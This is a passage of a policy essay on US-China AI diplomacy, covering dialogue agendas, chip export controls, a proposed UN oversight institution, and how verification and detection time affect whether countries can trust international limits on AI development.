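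Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, while his ministries objected to the new chip rules. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested an agenda in which the two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them, and bring in more countries. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

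These positions overlap on testing and incident reports but conflict over chips. Washington would learn from a register how much computing power China has and where it gets its chips, which is the information American officials need to tighten their export controls. China has good reason to refuse unless the agreement restricts how the United States may use the information, or relaxes the controls in return. A shared set of tests is a more plausible next step than an arms control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

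### The proposed UN institution

The Call for Control's signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could convene states after a model crossed a threshold. It could hardly do so in time unless it had its own way of finding out about the crossing. Anthropic reported crossing its research threshold in an amended prospectus, but a less open company might have reported nothing. The UN brief on verification says more generally that companies' own reports don't replace external oversight.

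Even if the institution had inspectors, it would struggle to penalize an American or Chinese developer that broke a limit. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, but the United States and China can each veto any penalty there. The institution would therefore have more power over smaller countries than over the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues deal with this by giving the United States and China the first seats on an executive council and supporting each country's own checks on the other. Their plan fits the balance of power better, but other governments might see little reason to obey a council led by two countries.

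An agreement could attract countries by offering them something in return. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications. This would appeal most to countries with no frontier developer, which give up little by accepting a limit. It would appeal less to the United States, which neither signed the Call nor supported the November resolution on the UN's role.

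### Whether limits favour the less scrupulous side

The most common objection to any international limit is that only honest countries will obey it. If American companies stop at a threshold and Chinese ones secretly continue, the United States gives up its lead and the dangerous model is built anyway, controlled by a government that broke its word. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

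The United States could require testing or pause for a few weeks on its own without losing its lead. mtslive's *America First* argues that no other country can currently produce a frontier model, so American developers could slow down without being overtaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would have too small an effect to matter to the race. Neither argument supports a long unilateral halt, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months.

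Verification is meant to answer the objection for longer limits, because each country would keep to the agreement only while it had evidence that the other was doing so. That evidence has to arrive in time. If the 20,000 hidden chips can finish a dangerous model in 90 days, finding them after a year is too late. But if inspectors find them after 60 days, and the honest country has kept its own chips and staff ready, it can resume work and the cheating country has gained about two months.

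A country that leads in AI can accept slower detection of violations than one that is behind. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States leads China by about six and a half months, so it could discover a Chinese violation after three months and still be ahead, unless the secret project had sped up by automating its research. China would remain behind even if both countries complied, and would fall further behind if American companies cheated for three months. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to ask for faster and more intrusive checks than Americans need, although China is more secretive and would find it harder to admit inspectors in return.
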